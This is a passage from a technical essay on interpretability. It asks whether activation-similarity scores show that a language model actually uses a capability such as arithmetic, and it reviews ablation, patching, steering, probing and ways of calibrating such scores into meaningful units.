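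The forbidden concept probably still affected the output, by keeping a word out of it. The model mentioned the concept in 10% of its outputs when the prompt left it out, and in 12% when the prompt banned something unrelated, but never when the prompt banned the concept itself. (The study excluded outputs that broke the ban from some of its analyses. If it did so here, the zero is partly a result of that exclusion.) Ramnauth and Scassellati say that their results don't determine the causal role of these representations. A good test would be to remove the concept's direction from the model's activations. If the model then started mentioning the concept, it had been using the concept to avoid mentioning it. Arithmetic could similarly shape an answer that contains no numbers, for instance when a model works out that a customer can't afford something and recommends something else.

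### Removing a direction

Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along the reference and lets the model carry on. If the reference r has length one, the new activation is

a′ = a − (a · r) r

Suppose this lowers a model's accuracy on sums from 90% to 40% but doesn't affect its accuracy on capital cities. Then the correct sums depended on something along r, at that layer and position.

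An ablation can exaggerate this dependence. Almost any damage to an activation can make a model worse, so we need to compare the result with the effect of removing random directions. Setting the projection to zero can also remove more than the arithmetic. If ordinary text has a projection of 10 on r and sums have 11, the formula removes all 11 and produces an activation unlike any the model computes on real text. Later layers may then fail for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. Setting the projection to 10 instead removes only the part that distinguishes sums.

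Ablation can also miss real use, because later layers may compensate. Suppose an early layer adds 3 to the log-odds of the right answer, and a later layer adds whatever is needed to bring the total to 4, which is normally 1. If we ablate the early layer's contribution, the later layer adds 4 and the total stays the same, so the early layer seems to have done nothing. If we repeat the ablation while holding the later layer's output at its original value, the total drops from 4 to 1. Both results are correct, because the early layer supplied most of the evidence for the answer on this occasion, but the answer would have been the same without it. Which result counts as "use" depends on the question being asked. The redundancy also raises the problem of how to share credit between the two layers.

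### Copying activations between runs

Patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. Take two word problems:

- Source: Tom has 5 apples and buys 3 more.
- Target: Tom has 7 apples and gives away 2.

We run the model on the source, save its activation at one layer and at the last token, and insert that activation at the same place while the model works on the target. Without patching, the model's answer to the target is 5. If patching changes the answer to 8, the activation carried the source's finished answer. If the answer changes to 9, the activation carried the operation, and the model added the target's own numbers. If the answer stays 5, the inserted activation didn't have enough effect to change it.

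Patching gives more information than an ablation, because the kind of error shows what the activation was carrying. Cheng and colleagues, for example, turned 5 + 3 into 5 − 3 by moving an operation. Patching also inserts an activation that the model computed itself, though into a context where that activation might never occur.

However, patching can reveal only what differs between the two runs. Both of Tom's problems need a calculation, so swapping their activations can separate addition from subtraction but can't show whether the model calculated at all. To show that, one of the runs has to use a closely matched problem that needs no calculation, like the expression-only problems discussed earlier.

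### Adding a vector

Steering adds a multiple of the reference, αr, to the activation. If this makes a model start doing arithmetic, the direction can cause arithmetic, but this doesn't show that it caused the arithmetic in an ordinary run. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) describes earlier work showing that steering can act through "dormant pathways", which are disconnected from where the information seems to be stored.

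A two-dimensional example shows how this could happen. Suppose coordinate u is 1 when the text involves arithmetic and 0 otherwise, but later layers never use it. They do use coordinate v, which is 0 on all ordinary text. The reference, r = (0.71, 0.71), points halfway between the two axes.

| What we do | Activation (u, v) | What later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| Run a text without arithmetic | (0, 0) | 0 |
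| Run a text with arithmetic | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Ablate r in the text with arithmetic | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 |
| Add r to the text without arithmetic | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 |
| Patch only the part along r into the text without arithmetic | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Patch the whole activation into the text without arithmetic | (1, 0) | 0 |

The reference detects arithmetic perfectly. Ablating it, adding it and patching along it all change the output, which seems to confirm that the model uses it. But the detection comes from u, which the model ignores, and the output changes because of v, which varies only when we intervene. Patching the whole activation has no effect, which shows that the model wasn't using the reference. If a single direction has a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it, its effect probably comes from something the model wasn't using.

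Another problem is that a large enough strength α makes a model's output incoherent. If a study measures only whether the output contains fewer sums, this incoherence could look like control over arithmetic.

### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) provides the classic evidence that detectability and use can differ. It tested which grammatical properties BERT relies on to predict a word from the text on both sides of it. Removing a single direction usually isn't enough to erase a property, because another probe can find it along a different direction. The researchers therefore trained a linear classifier to detect the property, removed the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words, and compared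 this with removing the same number of random directions.

Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly. (This is so high because the word itself was visible in the input.)

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
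| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can detect in it. Elazar and colleagues tested this by erasing six properties from a model's activations, one at a time. A probe could find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for guessing, yet erasing this information didn't lower the model's accuracy. Erasing coarse parts of speech lowered it by 32 percentage points, compared with about 4 for erasing random directions. Across the six properties, they found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and importance to the model, though six are too few to rule out a relationship.

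The results for grammatical relations show why the random control matters. Erasing the relations ruined word accuracy, but so did removing 738 random directions from the 768-dimensional space. Elazar and colleagues also gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Word accuracy recovered fully for coarse parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so erasing the relations must have destroyed other information too.

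The phrase-boundary result also covers only the information present just before BERT predicts the word, because that is where Elazar and colleagues removed it. They suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, leaving only a trace at the end. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, slightly more than the random control did.

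### When a detector steers the wrong way

Let s be the size of the arithmetic part of an activation, and let g be how quickly the log-odds of an output rise as the activation moves along the reference. When the arithmetic part is small, ablating it changes the log-odds by about −g × s. A similarity score estimates s but doesn't measure g, which depends on later layers.

If s is 2 and g is 1.5, the ablation lowers the log-odds by 3. If g is 0, the ablation has no effect, so the information is present but unused. If g is −1.5, the ablation raises the log-odds by 3, so the detected feature was making the output less likely.

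Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found that negative values occur in real models. In three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they computed differences of means from the outputs of individual attention heads for truthfulness, refusal, wealth-seeking, short-sightedness and willingness to be corrected. They kept the vectors that detected a concept well, then added or subtracted them. One vector from Qwen 2.5 14B detected wealth-seeking with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding more of it made the model's answers less wealth-seeking.

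They found three such inverted vectors for every combination of model and concept. These were the strongest among many heads, so the count doesn't show how common inversion is. But inversion seems common enough to matter in practice. A standard steering method picks the heads that detect a concept best and adds all their vectors. Reversing the ones that seemed inverted improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%.

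To identify inverted vectors without generating text, Torop and colleagues measured how steering one head changed the concept scores in later heads. Adding a normal vector generally made the later heads respond as if the concept were present, while adding an inverted vector made them respond as if it were absent. This difference separated the two kinds of vector with an AUROC of 0.91, but they treat it as a symptom of inversion rather than an explanation. One possible explanation is that some heads detect a concept and then dampen it, in which case the model would be using the detection to reduce the behaviour.

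The effect of turning off latents varies in size as well as sign. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a small study of two models, used sparse autoencoder latents that respond strongly to one kind of text and rarely to others. Turning off the latents for Spanish at layer 37 of Gemma 2 9B changed about 91% of the model's completions of Spanish prompts. Turning off the latents for formal English changed almost none of the completions at any layer in either model. Each language had only a dozen prompts, so the percentages are rough. Turning off latents usually shifted the model's confidence much more than its answers, so a measure of use based on probabilities can detect effects that a count of changed answers would miss.

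### Function vectors

The strongest case for treating similarity as a measure of use comes from reference vectors that make a model perform a task. A language model can often infer a task from a few examples in its prompt, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", and continue with "dirty". Researchers call this in-context learning. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the part of the network that carries the task, in four steps:

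1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate a task, and average the output of each attention head at the last token.
2. Run it on prompts with shuffled answers, such as "hot → small, big → cold", so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Replace one head's output in the shuffled run with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Choose the heads with the largest effects, averaged over many tasks, and add up their average outputs for the task in question. The total is the task's function vector.

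They then added this vector to the last token of prompts that contained no examples. Across six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, counting only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed "When I think of the word [X], it usually means", adding the vector raised how often it named the opposite of X from 0.3% to 67.7%.

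The result is weaker for vectors built in the usual way. Todd and colleagues also tried adding the plain average of a layer's activations over the demonstration prompts (the "mean of positives" method). On prompts without examples, this raised GPT-J's accuracy only from 5.5% to 9.5%. The function vector did much better because the researchers had selected its components for their causal effects. They had therefore shown that the model could use the vector before anyone compared new activations with it.

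*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023) introduced the closely related idea of a task vector, which researchers take from the activation at the prompt's last arrow (*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, 2025). *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that naturally formed task vectors are often weak and mixed with information about the particular question, and it proposes a training method that makes them cleaner. At least in transformers trained on artificial sequences, a vector that represents the task is also one that the model uses. The patching experiments in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) established that the model predicts the next state from the task information in its task vector alone, so that information has no other route to the output.

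### Similar vectors and effective vectors

Even if a function vector causes a model to perform a task, its cosine similarity with a new activation may be a poor measure of how much it contributed. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared causal effect and similarity directly, using relations such as opposites, plurals and translation. They wrote each task in three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice. They ranked every attention head in four models in two ways. One ranking used patching, much as Todd and colleagues did. The other used cosine similarity and favoured heads whose outputs were similar for prompts with the same relation, whatever the format.

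In every model, the five heads with the most consistent similarity scores were all different from the five with the largest measured effect on the answer, and the two top-20 lists shared at most four heads. Choosing heads by the consistency of their similarity scores would therefore mostly have selected heads with little measured effect. Patching from one format to another still identified the same causal heads, so the mismatch wasn't due to patching within a single format.

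The function vectors depended heavily on prompt format. For the same relation, vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors for different relations had an average cosine of 0.90 when they came from the same type of format. A high cosine with a function vector for opposites could therefore mean only that the prompt was formatted like the ones used to produce the vector.

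In the steering experiments, researchers gave the model "salty" in an ambiguous prompt. The vector for opposites from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from multiple-choice prompts instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, apparently because answer options start with one. Vectors built from the similarity-selected heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from. Amplifying those heads can therefore influence the output, and does so more consistently across formats, but the effects were usually smaller when the formats matched.

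Nadaf tested on a larger scale whether cosine similarity predicts steering success. For each of 12 tasks, Nadaf built steering vectors from eight differently worded prompts, then used the vector from one wording to steer the model on another, for a total of 4,032 combinations across six models. The task explained roughly 40% to 60% of the variation in success, and adding the cosine between the two wordings' vectors explained at most another 1.1 percentage points. This test compared vectors with each other rather than with individual activations, but again a closer match didn't mean a larger effect.

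Nadaf also found that steering can produce answers that the logit lens fails to find in the unsteered model's activations. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier activation to see which tokens rank highest. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, adding a vector for capital cities at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time. Without steering, the right capital was among the lens's top ten tokens at most 5.6% of the time at any layer. Steering worked but the lens failed in 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, while the reverse happened in three.

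This experiment is a reason not to treat a low score as proof that a capability wasn't used, because a linear readout can miss information that is there in another form. It doesn't show that a model can use a capability without any sign of it in the activations, because the lens tests for the answer, such as "Paris", rather than for the task of naming a capital. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, also found the answer in five of the ten cases.

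The same kind of intervention can also leave different traces in different models. When Nadaf steered the instruction-tuned Mistral model towards naming the colours of objects, the lens's success rate rose from 1% to 92%. Steering Llama towards capital cities also worked, but left the lens's success rate below 8%. A similarity score from a later layer might detect one of these interventions and miss the other.

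### Does a clearer task vector mean better performance?

If models use task vectors, they should do better on tasks they represent more clearly. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two families of tasks: finding the first word of a certain type in a sentence, such as the first noun, and applying a logical operation to binary numbers. The inputs looked alike across the tasks in each family, so a model had to infer the task from the examples.

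The task decodability measure takes an activation, finds the ten most similar activations in a collection from all the tasks, and checks whether most of them come from the same task as the original activation. A score of 1 means that this always identifies the right task. Models with 2 to 70 billion parameters were more accurate on tasks with higher decodability. Patching in the average activation for the right task improved performance by up to about 14% on clearly represented tasks, compared with about 2% on tasks whose activations overlapped with those of other tasks.

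This supports the idea that clearer representations help, but Han and colleagues also report results where decodability and accuracy diverge. They finetuned only the first ten or only the last ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and separately gave the original model a more informative prompt.

| Change | Decodability, word types | Accuracy, word types | Decodability, binary logic | Accuracy, binary logic |
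|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| Finetuning the first ten layers | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Finetuning the last ten layers | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Better prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Finetuning the last ten layers raised accuracy on binary logic by 40 percentage points without changing decodability. The activations that Han and colleagues measured were the same as before, but later layers used them better. The better prompt made the tasks even easier to identify than finetuning the first ten layers did, but accuracy was much lower. With that prompt, the model often failed at the task even though it clearly represented which task it was supposed to do.

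In terms of the earlier formula, the prompt changed s and the later finetuning changed g. A similarity score can detect only the change in s. Task decodability is also an average over a whole task, so even a strong correlation with accuracy wouldn't show how much a task vector contributed to any one answer.

### Maps of capabilities

We could also map many capabilities onto parts of a network, rather than build one reference for one capability, and check the map by ablation. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this, mainly in Gemma 2 2B, in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*. They ran the model on a large collection of tests, sorted its sparse autoencoder latents into 270 groups by which tests activated them, and linked each capability to a weighted set of groups. Suppressing the groups most strongly linked to a capability lowered the log-probability of correct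 answers more than suppressing unrelated groups did.

This is the right kind of test because it checks detected links against the model's output and compares them with a control. However, the researchers had already used the effects of interventions, along with activation and meaning, to decide which groups to link to which capabilities. Unless the final test used different data, this selection accounts for some of the difference between linked and unlinked groups. The test also doesn't show that a group contributes twice as much when it is twice as active, which a measure of the amount of use would require.

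### When similarity can stand in for use

We can test whether an arithmetic similarity score is a fair proxy for how much a model used arithmetic by running ablations on a sample of problems. For each problem, we record the score, replace the activation's projection on the reference direction with its average for matched texts that need no calculation, and measure the drop in the log-odds of the original answer. If problems with higher scores reliably show larger drops, and ablating random directions doesn't produce the same pattern, the score predicts how much the answer depends on that direction. We can then use the score on similar problems without repeating the ablation, which takes much more compute.

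The sample should include cases where arithmetic is present but the model doesn't need to do it, such as invoices with a question about the sender, problems with the answer printed above them, and requests that the user withdraws. If the score is high on these cases but ablation has no effect, the score tracks the presence of arithmetic whether or not the model uses it. Comparing problems on the same topic and in the same format also prevents topic or format from producing the whole correlation between the score and the effect of ablation.

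Activation similarity will work best as a proxy where later layers always respond to the reference in the same way and have no other route to the answer, as in the transformers trained on artificial sequences. Researchers should check it again after any change to the model, since finetuning Llama's last ten layers changed how the model used activations that had stayed the same. They should also check it for each new prompt format, because the multiple-choice vectors promoted brackets instead of opposites.

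Low scores need a separate test because a model may use a capability in ways the reference misses. For example, a model might recall the answers to small sums but calculate large ones, using a different activation direction for each. A reference built from large sums would then give a small sum a low score, even if the model's arithmetic ability produced the answer. Ablating the reference direction would also have little effect, so both results would wrongly suggest that the model did no arithmetic. Patching whole activations between matched problems is a better check here because it doesn't rely on the reference.

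## Giving the score a unit

A similarity score of 0.4 has no unit. One way to supply a unit is to compare the score with how much it varies on ordinary text. Another is to calibrate it on tasks that need a known number of calculations. A third is to set similarity aside and measure how much worse the model does when a researcher removes the capability. These units measure different things, so the same model answer can score high on one and zero on another.

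### Standard deviations of ordinary text

The simplest statistical unit is the standard deviation of the arithmetic score across many ordinary texts. A new text's score is then the number of standard deviations its projection is above the average for ordinary texts. If ordinary texts have an average projection of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, a word problem with a projection of 6 scores 4.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) develops this idea in much more detail. Wilam studied how OpenCoder-1.5B, a small model trained on code, responds to 188 Python constructs, such as the `for` loop. For each construct, the method produces a profile, which is a list with one number for each of the model's 147,456 neurons (here, the hidden units in the layers between the attention steps).

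A program writes the prompts. Wilam first measured, in 253,398 Python files, how often real code uses various names, levels of nesting and neighbouring statements. The program then draws each of these at its measured rate and logs every draw, so other researchers know exactly which population of prompts the profile describes and can sample it again. There are three sets of prompts:

- Set A has the construct in its role, such as a `for` loop.
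- Set B has the same token outside that role, such as the word "for" in a comment.
- Set C is ordinary code with no particular target.

Set B provides the negative examples, and set C provides the unit. For each neuron, set C gives an ordinary average μ₀ and an ordinary standard deviation σ₀, and each activation x on the other sets becomes

z = (x − μ₀) / σ₀

The neuron's entry in the profile is its average z on set A minus its average z on set B. An entry of 2 means the neuron responds more strongly to a `for` loop than to the bare word, by two of its ordinary standard deviations. Wilam computes μ₀ and σ₀ separately for 20 kinds of position, because a neuron may behave differently on a keyword near the start of a prompt than on a name near the end.

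To measure noise, Wilam draws the prompts twice, using the same basic code shapes with new names and surroundings. The two batteries, called twins, give two profiles, and the distance between them is the noise unit:

d = √(2(1 − cos))

The median cosine between twins was 0.986, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.17. This distance is the noise level against which other cosines can be judged. A cosine of 0.91 between two profiles corresponds to a distance of 0.42, about 2.5 times the noise, although it may look like close agreement.

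Wilam runs nine checks before using a profile. Two of them test whether a profile appears when there is nothing to find, and a battery must pass both. The other seven determine what the profile can be used for.

| Check | Result on OpenCoder-1.5B |
|---|---|
| Do two batteries give the same profile? | Median cosine of 0.986 |
| How many prompts does a stable profile need? | A median of 56 of the 720 in each set |
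| Does prompt length matter? | For a median of 2.4% of neurons, but 49% for `for` and 55% for `with` |
| Does the mix of prompts matter? | Changing it moves the profile by a median of 2.34 noise units |
| Are the error ranges wide enough? | Yes at the median, but too narrow for 33 constructs |
| Do sets A and B have the same neighbouring statements? | No, for all eight constructs where this applies |
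| Does a profile survive shuffling the A and B labels? | No: the real profile is at least 7.2 times the null's 95th percentile |
| Do two halves of one set differ as much as A and B? | No: the real profile is at least 6.0 times the null's 95th percentile |
| Does the lower limit on σ₀ matter? | Hardly, at most 0.035 noise units |

The result for the mix of prompts matters most for arithmetic. Drawing new prompts from the same population barely changes a profile, but changing the proportions of different kinds of prompt changes it by more than twice the noise. An arithmetic reference built mostly from invoices could therefore differ from one built mostly from school exercises, even if each were very precise. The noise unit is somewhat too small because the twins share their basic code shapes, so Wilam computes error ranges by resampling the shapes.

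A high cosine between twins isn't evidence that the model has learned the construct, either. Two versions of the network with random weights still had twin agreements of 0.71 and 0.72, presumably because even random weights pass on some of the difference between the prompts. The useful baseline for 0.986 is therefore 0.71 rather than zero.

### What a standard unit adds

The profile can show differences that a probe's accuracy doesn't. Wilam trained probes to tell set A from set B, and their median accuracy was 0.998 at the first saved checkpoint of training and 0.999 at the last. Accuracy is near its maximum for nearly every construct, so it can't show which ones the model represents more strongly or how that changes during training.

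Wilam defines a construct's carriers as the 5% of neurons with the largest entries in its profile. In Python, the word "for" can introduce either a loop or a comprehension, which is a compact way to build a list. These two roles share about a quarter of their carriers. That is well above the 5% that two random sets would share, but far below the 87% that the twin batteries for the loop share. Probes separated the two roles almost perfectly, which shows that they differ but not how much they have in common.

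The standard deviation is less useful for comparing amounts, because it can change while the response stays the same. The neurons' ordinary spreads shrank as OpenCoder trained. The standardised size of the profile grew for 144 of the 169 constructs that Wilam analysed in full, while the raw size shrank for 148. The `for` loop's raw size fell from 184.5 to 96.0 between the first and last checkpoints, while its standardised size rose from 239.6 to 251.5. Wilam therefore uses raw units to compare sizes across training.

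The choice of ordinary text has the same effect. The word problem with a projection of 6 is 4 standard deviations above the average for web pages if their projections have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. It is only 0.5 standard deviations above the average for mathematics textbooks if theirs have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

Comparing capabilities in standard deviations is harder still, because rare capabilities get higher scores. Suppose a capability has a raw score of 1 (full use) in a fraction p of ordinary texts and 0 in the rest. The average is p, and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). If arithmetic appears in 10% of texts, full use is 0.9 / 0.3, or 3 standard deviations above average. If translation from Welsh appears in 0.1% of texts, full use is about 32 standard deviations above average. A text that fully uses both would seem to use over ten times as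 much Welsh translation as arithmetic, because Welsh translation is rarer.

Wilam's profiles describe a model's average response to hundreds of prompts, so they don't score individual texts. To score individual texts for arithmetic, we could build a reference from each of two twin batteries and score every text with both. If one text scores 4.1 and 3.7 and another scores 3.9 and 3.8, the scores differ as much between references as between texts, so we shouldn't say which text used more arithmetic. This comparison measures only the noise from building the reference, and interference from the text's other features adds more error.

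### Calibrating against a known number of operations

To read a score as an amount of arithmetic, we can calibrate it. We would write problems that need 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 operations, record their scores, and fit a curve that converts a score into a number of operations.

The problems must differ only in the number of operations. *GSM-AB*, a set of problems in *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026), is a good template. It has 100 problems for each combination of operation count, from two to six, and number size, from three to six digits. All problems with the same number of operations have the same structure, so changing the size of the numbers doesn't change the structure. A calibration would also need problems with zero and one operation, which GSM-AB lacks. The problems must also be the same length. Each could have eight sentences with a number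 in each, and the sentences not needed for the answer could give facts such as how many windows a shop has.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, show what can happen without such matching. They took deductive, inductive and abductive questions from three separate collections, and a probe on Qwen3-14B identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. After they removed everything that could be predicted from the collection, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance. But each kind of reasoning came from only one collection, so removing the effect of the collection necessarily removed the differences between kinds of reasoning too, and the drop doesn't show that the model lacks representations of them. Likewise, if all the eight-operation problems came from one textbook and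 all the zero-operation ones from another, no later correction could separate arithmetic from textbook style.

The next step is to fit the curve with isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing curve with the smallest squared error, without assuming any particular shape. If five problems, ordered by score, need 0, 1, 4, 2 and 8 operations, the 4 and the 2 are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average and returns 0, 1, 3, 3 and 8. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) notes that this flexibility makes the method prone to overfitting when there are few examples.

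The following numbers are invented. The second column gives average scores for worksheets. We fit the curve to these scores by drawing straight lines between the points. We then apply it to contracts, where every score is 0.15 higher, and to role-play, where the response to each operation is half as large.

| True operations | Worksheet score | Contract score | Operations read from contract | Role-play score | Operations read from role-play |
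|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 4 | 0.275 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 8 | 0.35 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 8 | 0.40 | 1.7 |

On worksheets, the curve converts a score of 0.525 into three operations, even though the scores rise in uneven steps. The conversion is less precise at higher counts, where the scores have nearly levelled off. A random error of 0.05 in the score changes the result by a quarter of an operation between 0 and 1 operations, but by two operations between 4 and 8.

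On the new formats, the estimates are in almost perfect order, but the amounts are badly wrong. The curve assigns most of one operation to a contract that needs none, and fewer than two operations to role-play that needs eight. It also gives four-operation and eight-operation contracts the same estimate, its maximum, because both scores are above its range. As before, subtracting a baseline would correct the estimates for contracts but not for role-play, which would also need examples with a known positive number of operations. A format that changed the curve's shape would need a new curve.

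The mix of calibration problems affects the result even when the format stays the same. Suppose problems with no operations and problems with one operation are equally likely to score 0.2. If the calibration set has equal numbers of each, the curve converts 0.2 into 0.5 operations. If nine in ten problems have no operations and the rest have one, the curve converts 0.2 into 0.1 operations.

### Does calibration carry over in practice?

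Studies of other scores have found the same kind of failure. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) trained probes on four models to judge whether medical answers were correct. The training text was textbook prose, and the test used separate facts, each written as textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and a casual message. The AUROC was only about 0.10 lower on average in the other three styles than in textbook prose, so the probes still ranked answers fairly well. But for one model, the best cutoff between correct and incorrect answers ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style.

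Before correction, the probes' probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by 0.34 on average. A simple S-shaped correction reduced this to 0.14, while isotonic regression reduced it only to 0.23, probably because about 100 calibration examples were too few for it. A simple curve might also work better for an arithmetic calibration with a handful of problems per level.

In protein-structure prediction, *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (2026) similarly reports that an isotonic curve fitted to one collection of predicted structures generally gave the wrong success rates on another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives two conditions for correcting such a curve by reweighting the original examples: a given input must have the same chance of each label in both settings, and the original examples must cover the range of the new ones.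 For arithmetic, the analogous requirement is that the same score means the same number of operations everywhere, which the contracts in the invented example violate.

*On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some encouraging evidence from models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The researchers grouped mathematics problems into five levels of difficulty and recorded activations just before the reasoning began. They then subtracted the average activation for level 1 from the average for each harder level.

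The four difference vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosines of about 0.99 at the best layers, so cosine similarity could barely distinguish them. (The vectors share level 1 as a baseline, which raises the cosines, but unrelated averages of equal length would give only about 0.5.) The vectors' lengths grew roughly in proportion to the extra reasoning tokens that the harder problems took, and tokens are a natural unit. A linear predictor on the same kind of activation had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the number of reasoning tokens.

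Steering experiments supported the idea that the vector affects how long a model reasons, but not that equal steps along it change the length by equal amounts. On a set of hard science questions, subtracting the vector from a 32-billion-parameter model cut its reasoning from 5,881 tokens to 266, and adding it raised the length to 7,274. In a 14-billion-parameter model, subtracting the vector cut the reasoning from 6,366 tokens to 886, but adding it also shortened the reasoning, to 5,137.

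The number of reasoning tokens is also only a rough measure of how much arithmetic a model did. One model wrote 2,253 tokens when calculating 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, and reached −50 by several methods. A score calibrated in tokens would include this checking as well as the initial calculation.

Calibration also assumes that the same direction works at every level of difficulty. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a truth probe trained on one level had an AUROC of 0.57 on the next, where checking a statement takes more intermediate steps. A probe trained on that harder level had 0.82. If arithmetic behaves like this, an eight-operation problem could score low on a reference built from two-operation problems because the direction has changed. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) trained probes to recognise which step of its written reasoning a model had reached, and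 these probes transferred to free-form answers with accuracies above 0.82 at the best layer. A direction for the current step may be more stable than one for total difficulty, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

A model may do fewer operations than a problem calls for. It can recall a familiar sum or skip steps that cancel out, such as adding 5 and then subtracting 5. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), models trained to look up chains of facts went through each step. Interfering with the first fact mattered most in the first layer, and interfering with later facts mattered in later layers. But *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found no such progression to deeper layers in general-purpose models. A calibration for those models needs similar interventions to confirm that the eight-operation problems involve more calculation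 inside the network.

### Loss when the capability is removed

A score in causal units measures the effect of an ablation, so it measures use rather than similarity. The unit can be accuracy points or nats, the unit of loss computed with natural logarithms. An ablation that raises the loss on the right token by 1 nat divides that token's probability by about 2.7.

Wilam tested whether the carriers matter by setting them to zero and measuring the loss at tokens that Python's grammar largely determines, such as the colon at the end of a loop's first line. The test was possible for 16 constructs. At the last pretraining checkpoint, removing a construct's carriers raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than removing a random set of the same size, which multiplies the probability of the right token by about 0.67. The 95% range for the median was 0.10 to 0.70 nats. The effect was positive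 for 14 of the 16 constructs and largest for `try`, at 5.95 nats.

The effect had grown from 0.06 nats at the first checkpoint, even though the raw size of the response shrank over training for most constructs. The ablations cover far fewer constructs than the size measurements, but this is another reason not to treat a larger activation as greater use.

Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, adds that the carriers keep changing throughout training. When Wilam removed an early checkpoint's carrier neurons from the final model, the loss rose by a median of 0.14 nats, which could not be distinguished from the effect of removing a random set. The model had come to depend on different neurons, so a reference needs a new causal test at every checkpoint.

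A nat has the same definition everywhere, but removing the same amount of evidence can raise the loss by different numbers of nats. Suppose removing arithmetic lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 4. If they fall from 10 to 6, the right answer remains almost certain and the loss rises by only 0.002 nats. If they fall from 1 to −3, the model's answer goes from right to wrong and the loss rises by 2.7 nats. The change in log-odds, 4 in both cases, better measures how much evidence the capability supplied, while the change in loss better measures how much the model needed the capability.

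Where we measure the loss also matters. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) found that when models had written out their reasoning, the loss on the final answer was below 0.004 nats, because the reasoning already contained the answer. Deleting the reasoning raised this loss by 1.2 to 1.7 nats. If we ablated arithmetic only at the final answer, a model that had just done a long calculation would seem not to need arithmetic. We would have to ablate it while the model writes the reasoning and measure the loss on that reasoning.

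The score's zero point depends on what replaces the removed activation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that researchers have used zeros, the average over a dataset, or the activation from another input. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats these choices as different doses of the same intervention. Replacing an activation with zero can be a much larger dose than replacing it with its average. Dividing each result by the difference between the original runs gives a more standard scale. *reward-lens* (2026) analyses models that score other models' answers. On its scale, 1.0 means patching a component completely removes the preference for the better answer.

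### When either part is enough

Separate causal effects often don't sum to the combined effect. Suppose a model can answer 6 × 7 either by calculating or by recalling the answer, and each route is enough on its own. We give a right answer a value of 1 and a wrong one 0. Removing either route alone doesn't change the value, because the other still works, but removing both lowers it by 1. The separate effects add up to 0, and each suggests that the model didn't use the route that was removed.

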